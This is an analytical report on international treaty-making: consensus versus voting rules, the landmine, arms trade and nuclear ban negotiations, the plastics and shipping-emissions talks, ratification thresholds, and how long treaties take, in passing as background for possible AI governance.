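Fishing boats that break the rules still have to land their catch, so ports are a good place to enforce those rules. In March 2001 the fisheries committee of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization adopted a voluntary plan against illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing. In 2006, governments reviewing the 1995 agreement on fish stocks recommended binding minimum standards for ports, and cited the existing voluntary standards as a reason to go further. Governments adopted the Port State Measures Agreement in November 2009, and it entered into force in June 2016. Its members must refuse entry to boats they have good evidence engaged in such fishing, and inspect others.

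Binding standards benefit countries with strict ports, because illegal catches otherwise go to neighbouring ports with weaker rules. Kravik also stresses that the 2001 plan was not a compromise between governments that wanted a treaty and governments that refused one. Rich and poor countries in several regions supported the later proposal for a treaty. The Arctic fisheries treaty developed in a similar way, from a declaration by five coastal states that already agreed on what they wanted.

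The debris guidelines, by contrast, began as the most that a committee working by consensus could accept. Such texts can make a treaty less likely, because opponents can argue that the problem has already been addressed. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed by consensus a set of non-binding principles on business and human rights, and in 2014 it opened talks on a treaty. By 2021 the United States, the European Union, Japan, Canada, Australia and Britain were among those avoiding the talks, and Kravik saw almost no chance of a treaty with global support. The World Health Organization's voluntary strategies on diet (2004) and alcohol (2010) have not led to treaties either.

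An American competition official told Bradley and colleagues that non-binding agreements are "trust-building exercises", which the United States uses with countries such as China, India and Russia before considering firmer commitments. Earlier American officials, however, began with binding agreements while they were trying to spread the American model of competition law, and became more cautious once other countries had adopted it.

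These are only a few cases, and governments might have agreed on port inspections without the 2001 plan, since their interests already overlapped. Still, the reason a text was voluntary can help predict whether a treaty will follow. Governments that are still testing a rule may later make it binding. If a major power accepted the text only because it was voluntary, a treaty will probably have to wait until that government changes its mind or the others go ahead without it.

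## Negotiating forums and decision rules

Governments that want to go ahead with a treaty without a reluctant power usually have to change forum first, because the established forums for weapons treaties work by consensus. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva produced the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it has not produced a treaty since India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty there in 1996. Australia took the finished text of the test ban to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote of 158 to 3.

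Decisions also require consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its members negotiate protocols on particular weapons and discussed autonomous weapons under the same rule in the years before their 2026 review conference.

Under a consensus rule, governments have less reason to stay away because the others cannot outvote them, and a text that every major power has accepted is more likely to bind the states that matter. The Chemical Weapons Convention was negotiated by consensus.

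### Why consensus gets harder as membership grows

If each state independently has a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a text, the chance that all *n* states accept it is 0.99 to the power *n*. That is 90 per cent for 10 states, 28 per cent for 128 (about the size of the UN in 1970) and 15 per cent for 190. For even odds of consensus among 190 states, each would need a 99.6 per cent chance of accepting.

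Under a two-thirds rule, 64 states must oppose a text to defeat it if all 190 vote. Even if each had a 20 per cent chance of opposing it, the expected number of opponents would be only 38, and defeat would be very unlikely.

Governments with similar interests, however, object together, so their objections are not independent. At the plastics talks in Geneva in August 2025, Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded Kuwait speaking for a group of "like-minded countries" and Saudi Arabia for the Arab Group. If 190 states acted as 20 independent blocs, each with a 1 per cent chance of objecting, the chance of consensus would be 82 per cent, instead of the 15 per cent for 190 states acting independently.

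The chance that a state will object also varies widely. It is close to zero for most governments on most subjects, but an oil exporter is almost certain to object to a limit on plastic production. A larger membership matters mainly because it is more likely to include at least one state with a strong reason to refuse.

A government that would be embarrassed to object alone may do so once another has. A chair can sometimes win over an objector by changing the text. A government that would accept the treaty can therefore still benefit from having a veto, by threatening to object unless it gets something in return.

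### The landmine process

In 1996 and 1997 a group of governments developed another way to negotiate a weapons treaty. They left the forum where talks had failed and set their own deadline. Only states that accepted the treaty's aim could participate fully, and those states could vote if they failed to reach consensus. Later campaigns copied much of this approach.

The campaign against landmines began in 1992 with six non-governmental organisations, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*. By the spring of 1996, more than 40 governments supported a complete ban. But the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), who finished reviewing its mine rules on 3 May, could agree only on tighter restrictions. Two Red Cross lawyers recall in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) that many people thought these were the strictest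 rules possible at the time.

Canada invited the governments that favoured a ban to meet in Ottawa that October, and about 50 took part. At the end of the meeting the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked all governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Nobody had yet negotiated one, and the invitation surprised the delegations.

Austria circulated a first draft within weeks. In December the General Assembly voted 157 to none, with 10 abstentions, to urge states to pursue a ban. Attendance at the meetings grew from 111 governments in Vienna in February 1997 to 121 in Bonn in April and about 155 in Brussels in June.

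Many of these governments did not want a ban. In Brussels, however, 97 of them signed a declaration that accepted a comprehensive ban as the goal. Only states that had endorsed this declaration could vote at the final conference, in Oslo in September, while the others could observe. This restriction probably mattered as much as the voting rule, because without it many opponents could have come to Oslo and voted for exceptions.

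The United States decided in August 1997 to take part fully in the mine-ban negotiations, which tested their two-thirds voting rule. It wanted to keep using mines in Korea, to keep an anti-tank weapon that contained anti-personnel mines, and to have the right to leave the treaty if attacked. Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to support some of these demands. But the African states, about a third of the participants, refused to weaken the ban, so the United States could not win a two-thirds majority. It withdrew rather than force a vote it would lose, according to a report from the conference, *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997).

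The chairman, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, never called a vote. One participant told Velin that the chair could just announce where the majority lay. The conference finished before its three weeks were up. In December, 121 governments signed the treaty in Ottawa, only 14 months after Axworthy's speech.

Campaign groups played an unusually large part in the landmine treaty negotiations. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines attended the Oslo conference as an observer, and at least four governments (Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands) included someone from a campaign group in their delegations. Some of these delegates negotiated the article on helping mine victims and clearing mines. Human Rights Watch (2011), itself one of the campaigners, recalls that many of the meetings were meant to build political will rather than to draft text. By coincidence, Diana, Princess of Wales,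 who had campaigned against mines, died the day before the Oslo conference opened, which helped the campaign by drawing the world's press to the subject.

The change of forum affected the treaty's content as well as its speed. Negotiators in Geneva had treated mines as a matter of arms control, which normally requires detailed checks on compliance. Germany wanted such checks in the new treaty. The Red Cross preferred as much verification as possible but urged governments not to let it delay a clear ban. It pointed out that states had largely respected earlier bans without verification. The landmine convention has no inspectorate like that of the Chemical Weapons Convention. One senior source told Velin that the loose provisions on definitions and verification had made it harder for Russia, China and India to join.

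### Cluster munitions

The same thing happened with cluster munitions ten years later. In November 2006 the CCW's members could not agree to negotiate a binding treaty on these weapons. Norway then invited interested governments to Oslo, where 46 of them agreed in February 2007 to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. After further rounds in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, 107 states adopted the convention in Dublin on 30 May 2008, about 15 months after the process began. The Cluster Munition Coalition, which included many groups from the landmine campaign, lobbied governments throughout.

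The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan took no part in the negotiations. They still influenced the text indirectly, because American allies insisted on being able to fight alongside forces that use cluster munitions. The convention allows this, which let Britain and other NATO members join.

The large stockholders meanwhile continued to discuss cluster munitions in the CCW. By 2011 they had a draft protocol that would have banned only those made before 1980. The states that had gone outside the CCW to get a full ban objected that the draft would legitimise newer munitions, and under the consensus rule they could block it. Kravik notes that critics saw the draft as a step backwards from the 2008 convention. However, it would have applied to countries that the convention does not cover.

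### The Arms Trade Treaty

Negotiations on the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets common standards for exporting conventional weapons, began under a consensus rule and ended with a vote. The General Assembly first took up the idea in 2006. The United States agreed to negotiate only if the conference worked by consensus. The conference ended without agreement in July 2012 after the United States asked for more time.

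At a second conference, in March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the final text. Mexico suggested that the conference could adopt it anyway, since the UN had no agreed definition of consensus, but Russia rejected this. Five days later the treaty's supporters put the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3 with 23 abstentions.

Putting the Arms Trade Treaty to a vote after consensus failed reduced participation much less than the landmine process had. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it but has never ratified it. China abstained but joined in 2020. Russia and India also abstained and have stayed out. Governments had negotiated by consensus until the last day, so most large exporters could already tolerate the text, and the vote was needed only to overcome the objections of the three states still blocking it.

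The earlier search for consensus also weakened the treaty. For example, its rules on ammunition are looser than its rules on guns, partly because of American objections. If negotiators make concessions to satisfy a government and it objects anyway, they cannot easily reverse those concessions when the text later goes to a vote.

### The nuclear weapons ban

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the most extreme case of states moving talks from a forum that requires consensus to one that votes. The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty review it by consensus, and their 2015 conference ended without an agreed document. Austria, Mexico and other countries without nuclear weapons then turned to the UN General Assembly, which voted 113 to 35 in December 2016 to open talks on a ban.

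No nuclear-armed state took part in negotiating the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Every NATO member except the Netherlands also stayed away, as did Japan, Australia and South Korea, which rely on American protection. The participating states needed only about four weeks of formal negotiation and adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention. The Netherlands cast the vote against. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, a coalition that had pressed for the talks, won the Nobel Peace Prize that year.

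More than 70 states have joined the treaty, but none of them has nuclear weapons. Kravik considers its aim of furthering disarmament "essentially unachievable from the beginning". He also cites some writers who call the treaty a major event and others who fear that it could undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### The plastics talks

In the talks on plastic pollution, the majority has so far stayed in a forum that in practice decides by consensus. The UN Environment Assembly opened the process in 2022, planning to finish in two years, and asked for a treaty covering the "full life cycle" of plastic. Many governments take this to include production, but oil-producing states do not.

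Rule 38.1 of the draft rules of procedure allowed members to decide by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed, as in the high seas talks. At the second session, in Paris in May 2023, India and Saudi Arabia asked to put the rule in brackets, which mark text as not yet agreed. India said the session could not move forward otherwise, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 30 May 2023* (2023). Down To Earth's *Plastic-free planet* lists China, Russia, Brazil and Iran among the other opponents of voting.

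The dispute over veto powers held up the talks for two days, although the timetable had set aside one morning for it, according to Climate Home News' *Row over veto powers holds up Paris plastic treaty talks*. It ended with a statement that governments had differing views, and delegates were to recall that statement if anyone invoked the rule.

Observers still disagree about whether the rule allowing votes in the plastics treaty talks is in force. The journalist Emma Bryce, who covered the talks, writes in *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?* that the rule was effectively bracketed. *The Consensus Syndrome*, from the newsletter backchannel1, argues that it remains in force and that negotiators are afraid to use it. *To Advance the Plastics Treaty, Negotiations Must Move Past Abuse of Consensus* (2026), from IPEN, a network that campaigns against toxic pollutants, agrees that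 the rules allow a vote. No government has yet tried to settle a question of substance by vote.

The last full round of negotiations on a plastics treaty, in Geneva in August 2025, ended without an agreed text. Two days before the end, the chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, circulated a draft that did not address plastic production. Dozens of delegations protested, while India and China were willing to work from it. A revised draft came out just before one in the morning on the final day. Within a few hours Vayas announced that there was no agreement, and he resigned two months later.

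The two sides also disagree about how the future treaty's members should make decisions. In Geneva, 120 countries proposed letting the conference of the parties decide substantive matters by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. Others opposed this, so the deadlock could continue among the members even if governments adopt the treaty.

In February 2026, a one-day session of the plastic treaty talks elected Julio Cordano of Chile as the new chair. At an informal meeting in Nairobi that June, India rejected any cap on production and said that decisions by consensus would ensure "complete collective ownership", according to *India Seeks Plastic Pollution Consensus, Safeguards Development Rights* (2026). CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026) reports that in October Cordano thought a deal was possible in March 2027.

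Cordano's latest paper for negotiators, from early December, has wording that would exclude plastic production, or at least production levels, from the treaty. About 100 countries want the treaty to address the growth of production, and the United States and Saudi Arabia oppose any limit, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. Environmental groups reacted angrily, as the title of Ocean Conservancy's *A Gut Punch* suggests. Cordano answered that the text had to be one "everybody can accept". The need for consensus can thus change a treaty long before anyone formally objects, because the chair has to write a text that even the most reluctant governments might accept.

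### Whether a vote would help with plastics

Supporters of voting say that the mere possibility of a vote would change how governments bargain. David Azoulay of the Center for International Environmental Law told Bryce that nobody wants to be on the losing side of a vote, so governments that might lose have a reason to compromise. The Oslo landmine conference supports this, since governments there could have voted but reached agreement without doing so.

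Supporters of limits on plastic production may not have the two-thirds majority needed to adopt them by vote. Some 184 countries have taken part in the plastics talks. If all of them voted, the limits would need 123 votes and would fail with only 100. Abstentions do not count towards the total, so 100 votes would be enough if no more than 50 countries voted against. A credible threat to hold a vote might still produce a stronger treaty than the present talks, but it would not guarantee production limits.

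Consensus is not the only obstacle. In Geneva, the countries that wanted a strong treaty rejected the chair's weak draft, and Australia told the final meeting that the two sides' demands left no path to agreement. Bryce doubts that voting could have closed such a wide gap. Fernando Tormos-Aponte of the Just Transition Alliance, a coalition of environmental groups and unions, worries that countries outvoted on a text would leave.

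The climate negotiations offer evidence both for and against consensus. Oil producers blocked agreement on a voting rule in 1991, and governments have never adopted one, so they decide by consensus. Campaigners blame this for decades of slow progress. Yet governments adopted the Paris Agreement by consensus in 2015, with the support of all the great powers. Consensus can produce an important treaty when no major government is determined to stop it, though in Paris this required letting each country set its own target.

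Some supporters of a strong plastics treaty have suggested leaving the UN process, as the landmine campaigners left the CCW. Felix Wertli, Switzerland's lead negotiator, told Bryce that there was too little support for this. He suggested adopting some of the plastics measures under the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which allows voting. A separate treaty might work better for plastics than for weapons, because countries that buy plastic could affect producers abroad by changing what they import, while a country that gives up its own cluster munitions has no such influence over a country that keeps them.

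### The price of leaving consensus

| Treaty | Time from launch to adoption | How states adopted it | Great powers that have joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine convention | Under 12 months | Without a vote | None |
| Cluster munitions convention | 15 months | Without a vote | None |
| Arms Trade Treaty | More than 6 years | 154 to 3, with 23 abstentions | China |
| Nuclear weapons ban | 7 months | 122 to 1, with 1 abstention | None |

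The faster processes produced stronger prohibitions, but without the countries that mattered most. The states that stayed out of the cluster munitions talks held about 90 per cent of the stockpile. Kravik argues that powerful states can let such a process go ahead because they know the result will hardly affect them.

What a group of willing states gives up by leaving a forum depends on what the absent powers would have accepted if it had stayed. Delegates in Oslo told Velin that China and Russia would not sign any clear ban in the foreseeable future, so weakening the text for the United States would not have brought China and Russia in. If that was right, the real alternative was the existing CCW restrictions, and the campaign lost little by leaving. The states that left to negotiate on cluster munitions probably gave up more, because the major holders of those weapons were later prepared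 to accept a limited rule.

### Whether a ban can influence states outside it

Supporters of these bans reply that a treaty can make a weapon disreputable, so that even governments outside it use the weapon less. Maslen and Herby point to two older rules that most states came to observe despite early resistance. Two of the major powers voted against the 1899 ban on expanding "dum-dum" bullets, and some states took decades to ratify the 1925 protocol against the use of poison gas. This history suggests that early refusals need not be permanent, but it does not show that stigma was the cause, since armies also found gas hard to control and feared retaliation in kind.

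American policy on landmines and cluster munitions gives some support to the argument that a treaty can affect countries outside it. The United States joined neither convention, yet it largely stopped using these weapons for years. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, ended production in 2016 and told investors that the political environment had made export approvals hard to obtain. That is fairly direct evidence of such an effect, though concern about unexploded bomblets would have existed without the treaty.

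The restraint did not last once a major war began. Russia has used cluster munitions extensively in Ukraine since 2022, and Ukraine has used them too. In July 2023 the United States began sending its own to Ukraine, a decision President Biden called very difficult. Britain, Canada and other allies restated their opposition to the weapon. The stigma evidently made the transfer more awkward but did not prevent it. The stigma against landmines also did not stop five members from leaving the landmine convention over the threat from Russia.

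There is even less evidence that the nuclear ban has changed the behaviour of nuclear-armed states. None has joined the treaty or cited it as a reason for cutting its arsenal, and several are expanding theirs. Kravik accepts that the cluster munitions convention will stigmatise the weapons, but expects its global effect to stay limited. The war in Ukraine supports this view. Stigma seems to work best on governments that care what voters and allies think and can do without the weapon.

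## Ways of writing a treaty so that states can join

Governments that want reluctant powers to join a treaty can make joining easier by postponing the demanding duties, letting each state choose its own, or counting silence as consent. All of these methods bring in members, but they usually weaken the rules or delay their effect.

### Framework conventions and their protocols

A framework convention, the form Singapore has suggested for AI, sets principles and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later agreements. The 1992 UN climate convention is the best-known example. The General Assembly opened the talks in December 1990, and governments finished in May 1992, in time for the Rio summit that June. Members must publish inventories of their emissions, report on their policies and meet regularly. European governments wanted industrialised countries to bring their emissions back to 1990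 levels by 2000. The United States would not accept a binding target, so the convention includes this only as an aim. The US Senate gave its consent in October 1992, and nearly every state has joined.

A framework convention postpones the hard bargaining, and a government that accepted the framework can still refuse the protocol, as the United States did with Kyoto. A less obvious drawback is that every member helps write the later rules, including those that joined because the framework required little of them. Where members decide by consensus, as they do on climate, the least willing can veto those rules.

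The World Health Organization's 2003 tobacco convention is also called a framework, but it contains much firmer duties. Parties must put health warnings on at least 30 per cent of the main surfaces of a cigarette packet within three years of joining. They must ban tobacco advertising within five years, unless their constitutions prevent it. The convention had 183 parties in April 2026, according to the United Nations. The United States signed it in 2004 but has never ratified it.

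The tobacco convention's only protocol, adopted in 2012 to curb illicit trade, has done worse than the convention itself. It took almost six years to enter into force, and well under half of the convention's parties have joined it. Most of what the convention achieved therefore came from its original text and the guidelines based on it. Negotiators who expect to add the important duties in a protocol should probably include as many as they can in the original treaty.

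Tobacco was an easier subject than climate, however. A government that bans cigarette advertising protects its own citizens whatever other governments do, so it has little reason to wait for them. Cutting emissions benefits every country, but the government that makes the cuts pays their whole cost.

### Pledges that each state sets for itself

The Paris Agreement avoided a fight over national targets by letting each government set its own. Every five years a party must submit a new pledge, which is supposed to go further than the last one. It must also take domestic measures to meet the pledge and report on its emissions and progress, but it has no legal duty to succeed. The committee that oversees compliance can advise a government that falls behind, but cannot punish it.

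This design made American membership possible. The targets were not binding, and the United States already had reporting duties under the 1992 convention, so President Obama could bring the country in by executive agreement. The United Nations counted 194 parties in April 2026, including China, India and Russia.

The drawback is that the pledges add up only to what governments are willing to offer. The UN Environment Programme estimated in late 2025 that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century even if every government kept its pledge, and by about 2.8°C under existing policies. The agreement's goal is to stay well below 2°C. Fewer than 20 parties met the February 2025 deadline for new pledges, and the others faced no penalty for being late.

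Forecasts of warming have fallen since 2015, so supporters can argue that the pledges have helped. Some of the drop surely comes from cheaper solar panels and batteries, which governments and companies would have bought anyway. Nobody has convincingly separated the two effects.

Letting states set their own pledges would be riskier for an activity that only two or three states carry out. A weak climate pledge from one country matters less because many others also emit. If two states accounted for most of an activity, the treaty would limit it only as far as those two chose, and they might pledge only what they already planned to do.

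### Amendments that take effect unless states object

Amendments that need a new round of ratification may never take effect. Members amended the 1960 convention on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, but none of the amendments won the required acceptance from two-thirds of the parties, according to *Conventions*, a guide from the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping.

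The IMO's members then adopted a rule called tacit acceptance. Under the 1974 version of the safety convention, most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. Amendments now usually take effect within 18 to 24 months.

The two rules differ in how they treat governments that do nothing. Suppose a treaty has 100 parties, of which 60 support an amendment, 20 oppose it and 20 never respond. The amendment fails under the old rule because it needs 67 acceptances. It succeeds under tacit acceptance because only 20 parties object, and blocking the amendment would take 34.

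Tacit acceptance has worked for decades on subjects such as ship design and equipment, but it ran into trouble when governments tried to use it for a carbon price. The IMO's Net-Zero Framework would limit emissions from ships' fuel and make ships that exceed the limits pay into a fund. The IMO's environment committee approved the draft in April 2025, at a meeting the United States did not attend, and planned to adopt it that October as an amendment to the main treaty on pollution from ships.

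In October the United States asked the committee to require explicit acceptance instead. BIMCO, an association of shipowners, reports in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that the committee came close to voting on this request before Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn. The committee voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*. The United States later wrote in a submission that tacit acceptance was "not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue", according to Shipping Telegraph's *US wants IMO to scrap Net-Zero Framework after formal submission*.

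The American request made tactical sense. Under tacit acceptance, the United States would have had to persuade a third of the parties to object, because too few merchant ships fly the American flag for it to block the framework on tonnage. Explicit acceptance would have required two-thirds of the parties to agree actively, which looked unattainable with the committee split almost in half.

The committee met again in London from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and once more did not vote on the framework. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that most members, including the European Union, China and Brazil, still supported the framework but accepted a weaker outline as the basis for further talks. The outline would drop the framework's two levels of targets, at least at first, and let shipping companies invest in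 clean projects instead of paying into the fund. A delegate told Carbon Brief that "no one really knows how it is supposed to work".

The new rules would start in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the delay, arguing that a forced decision would make it harder to agree on the guidelines and certification that the rules need (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). Several delegations have raised a more basic objection, that mandatory payments do not belong in the pollution treaty (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85*, 2026).

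Tacit acceptance makes it easier for an adopted amendment to take effect, which gives opponents a stronger reason to prevent its adoption. The procedure suits changes that carry out what states have already agreed. The carbon price was closer to a new agreement, and governments that had never agreed to it did not want to be bound by failing to object.

Under the International Health Regulations, WHO's binding rules on detecting and reporting outbreaks, each government can reject an amendment for itself within a set period but cannot block it for others. After the Covid-19 pandemic, members proposed more than 300 changes. They adopted a much smaller set by consensus in June 2024, and it took effect in September 2025, sooner than it could have if almost 200 states had needed to ratify it.

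However, eleven states initially rejected the changes, including the United States, Germany, Brazil and Canada. Seven of the eleven said their parliaments had to approve the changes first. An earlier amendment had made this problem worse by cutting the time for rejection from 18 months to ten. Different versions of the regulations now apply to different states. For example, the 2024 changes created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", which the states that rejected them have not accepted. This method would achieve little on a subject that a few states control, because any of them could opt out.

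### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but no government can sign it yet. Negotiators could not agree on how countries should share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, or what they should receive in return, so they left these questions to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, says the agreement will open for signature only after the Assembly adopts the annex. It will take effect 30 days after the 60th ratification, according to WHO.

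Under the main text, manufacturers in the system would aim to offer WHO 20 per cent of their output of vaccines, treatments and tests in a pandemic, and would donate at least half of that share. The annex has to specify who must sign up to this and what access they get.

The World Health Assembly (2025) asked for the annex by its 2026 session. Negotiators missed that deadline, and the Assembly extended it to May 2027. By mid-November 2026, they had held nine rounds of talks without reaching agreement. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that the Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, saw considerable progress on access and benefits. Further rounds will follow from January to March 2027.

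The remaining disagreements are substantial. African countries want access and benefits to have equal weight. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes their proposal to keep samples and data under national or regional control and require manufacturers to sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before using them. Others think companies may be able to get the genetic sequences elsewhere, which would weaken the bargaining position of the countries that provide them. At their September meeting, delegates were also still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026).

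Treaties often leave a hard question for later. Governments finished the Paris Agreement's rules on international carbon trading only in 2024, eight years after the agreement took effect. The Paris Agreement was in force while they negotiated, but none of the Pandemic Agreement's other duties, such as those on disease surveillance, can take effect until governments agree on the annex.

Developing countries probably had good reason to tie the rest of the agreement to the annex. If the rest had taken effect first, rich countries would have had less need to compromise on sharing vaccines. But the link also lets a government that dislikes the annex hold up the whole agreement.

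The high seas treaty took two years after opening for signature to collect 60 ratifications. Even if the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027 and governments ratify the Pandemic Agreement at the same pace, it would not take effect until mid-2029, more than seven years after negotiations began. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, has left WHO and may stay outside the agreement.

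### Whose ratification a treaty needs

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by the 44 states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors. Britain, China and Russia wanted a rule that would bring in India, Israel and Pakistan. The rule gave a veto to India, which had already made clear that it would not join on those terms.

Thirty years later, India, Pakistan and North Korea have still not signed the CTBT. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; the US Senate voted against it in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023. CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* reports Tonga's ratification in 2026, but Tonga is not one of the 44 states that must ratify before the treaty can enter into force.

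The treaty has still done some good, because its preparatory organisation runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations that detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. But inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. This limit matters more now that the United States has accused Russia and China of secret testing, which both deny. Lederer (2026) also reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume tests.

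The Paris Agreement used a more flexible rule. To take effect, it needed 55 parties that together produced at least 55 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, but no particular country's ratification was required. China and the United States, with about 38 per cent between them, joined on the same day in September 2016. India and the European Union followed within weeks, and the agreement took effect on 4 November, less than a year after its adoption.

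Donald Trump, who had promised to leave the Paris Agreement, won the American presidential election four days after it took effect. The agreement barred any notice of withdrawal for its first three years and then required a year's wait, so the United States could not leave until November 2020.

A percentage rule can still give a few countries a veto. On the official figures, the United States, China and Russia produced 45.5 per cent of emissions, so together they could have kept the Paris Agreement from taking effect. The Kyoto Protocol had a similar rule that counted only industrialised countries' emissions. After the United States refused to join, Russia alone could delay the protocol.

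The 2009 Hong Kong convention on dismantling old ships shows how long a treaty can take to enter into force when it depends on the few states that dominate an industry. It needed only 15 parties, but together they had to have 40 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage and enough capacity to recycle ships, and a handful of countries do most of the recycling. The convention met these conditions only when Bangladesh and Liberia joined in June 2023. It took effect two years later, 16 years after its adoption.

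Suppose five states carry out all of an activity, with shares of 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 per cent. A treaty that needs any 60 ratifications could take effect without any of the five, and it would then regulate none of the activity. If the treaty requires all five to ratify, even the state with 8 per cent can block it. If it requires ratification by states with at least 55 per cent of the activity, the largest state cannot block it alone but can do so with any one of the others.

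The percentage rule seems the best of these for such a subject. It protects governments that join early from being bound while most of their competitors are not, and it does not depend on the most hostile state joining. But no entry-into-force rule can make up for the absence of most of the states that matter. The percentage rule would not have brought the test ban into force, because the treaty lacks ratification by the United States, Russia and China, which have nearly all of the world's nuclear warheads.

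### How long treaties take

The table covers twelve treaties adopted since 1991, all of which are or will be open to every state. They include the main recent attempts to regulate weapons, climate, health, crime and the sea. They are prominent cases rather than a random sample, and five concern weapons.

| Treaty | Mandate | Adoption | Entry into force | Ratifications needed | Years to adoption | Years from adoption to force |
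|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate convention | Dec 1990 | May 1992 | Mar 1994 | 50 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Nuclear test ban | 1993 | Sept 1996 | Not in force | 44 named states | About 3 | More than 30 |
| Landmine convention | Oct 1996 | Sept 1997 | Mar 1999 | 40 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Rome Statute | Dec 1995 | July 1998 | July 2002 | 60 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Tobacco convention | May 1999 | May 2003 | Feb 2005 | 40 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
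| Cluster munitions convention | Feb 2007 | May 2008 | Aug 2010 | 30 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Dec 2009 | Apr 2013 | Dec 2014 | 50 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Paris Agreement | Dec 2011 | Dec 2015 | Nov 2016 | 55, with 55% of emissions | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| Nuclear weapons ban | Dec 2016 | July 2017 | Jan 2021 | 50 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| High seas agreement | Dec 2017 | June 2023 | Jan 2026 | 60 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Cybercrime convention | Dec 2019 | Dec 2024 | Not in force | 40 | 5.0 | Pending |
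| Pandemic Agreement | Dec 2021 | May 2025 | Not in force | 60 | 3.5 | Pending |

The median time from mandate to adoption is just over three years. For the nine treaties in force, the median wait between adoption and entry into force was 1.9 years, and the whole process took a median of 4.9 years. The three not in force will all take longer than 1.9 years to enter into force, so including them would raise the median wait to between 2 and 2.4 years.

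Some of the starting dates are a matter of judgment. The landmine and cluster munitions talks had no UN mandate, so the table dates the first from Canada's invitation and the second from the Oslo declaration. It dates the Arms Trade Treaty from the General Assembly's decision to call a negotiating conference, three years after the Assembly first took up the idea. Using the earlier date would hardly change the median. The table also leaves out talks that have not produced a treaty, such as those on plastics. This is a more serious problem because it makes negotiations look quicker than they usually are.

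Four of the treaties took less than 18 months to negotiate: the nuclear weapons ban, the landmine and cluster munitions conventions, and the climate convention. The negotiators of all four worked to a short timetable and left out something that would have taken longer to settle. The three weapons bans went ahead without the main military powers or an inspectorate. The climate negotiators kept the great powers in but gave up binding limits on emissions. None of the twelve treaties both placed burdensome, binding limits on all the great powers and was adopted within two years.

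Treaties that are negotiated quickly are not always ratified quickly. The nuclear weapons ban was the fastest to reach adoption, but of the nine treaties that have entered into force, only the Rome Statute took longer to do so. The number of ratifications required does not explain these delays well either. The Arms Trade Treaty needed 50 and took effect faster than the cluster munitions convention, which needed 30. The Paris Agreement had one of the more demanding thresholds but the shortest wait, largely because the two biggest emitters wanted it in force before the American election.

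## Treaties on new technologies before AI

A typical treaty takes five years from mandate to entry into force, and the technology it covers can change a great deal in that time. The finished text may describe equipment that nobody uses any more, yet stay in force because its members find it hard to amend. In *Jurisprudential space junk*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof compares outdated treaties to debris orbiting the Earth.

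Soldiers and civilians often use the same technology, so a ban on a weapon can also prohibit useful civilian products. Governments are also often reluctant to give up a technology before they know how large an advantage it could bring.

Since 1991 governments have still tried several times to write global rules for technologies that were new or did not yet exist.

| Subject | Trigger | Forum | Who had the technology | Result | Position in late 2026 |
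|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Chinese and American devices close to sale | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | China and the United States | Protocol, 1995 | In force, with all three great powers |
| Modified organisms | Commercial planting of modified crops | Biodiversity convention | Mainly the United States, Argentina and Canada | Cartagena Protocol, 2000 | In force, without those three |
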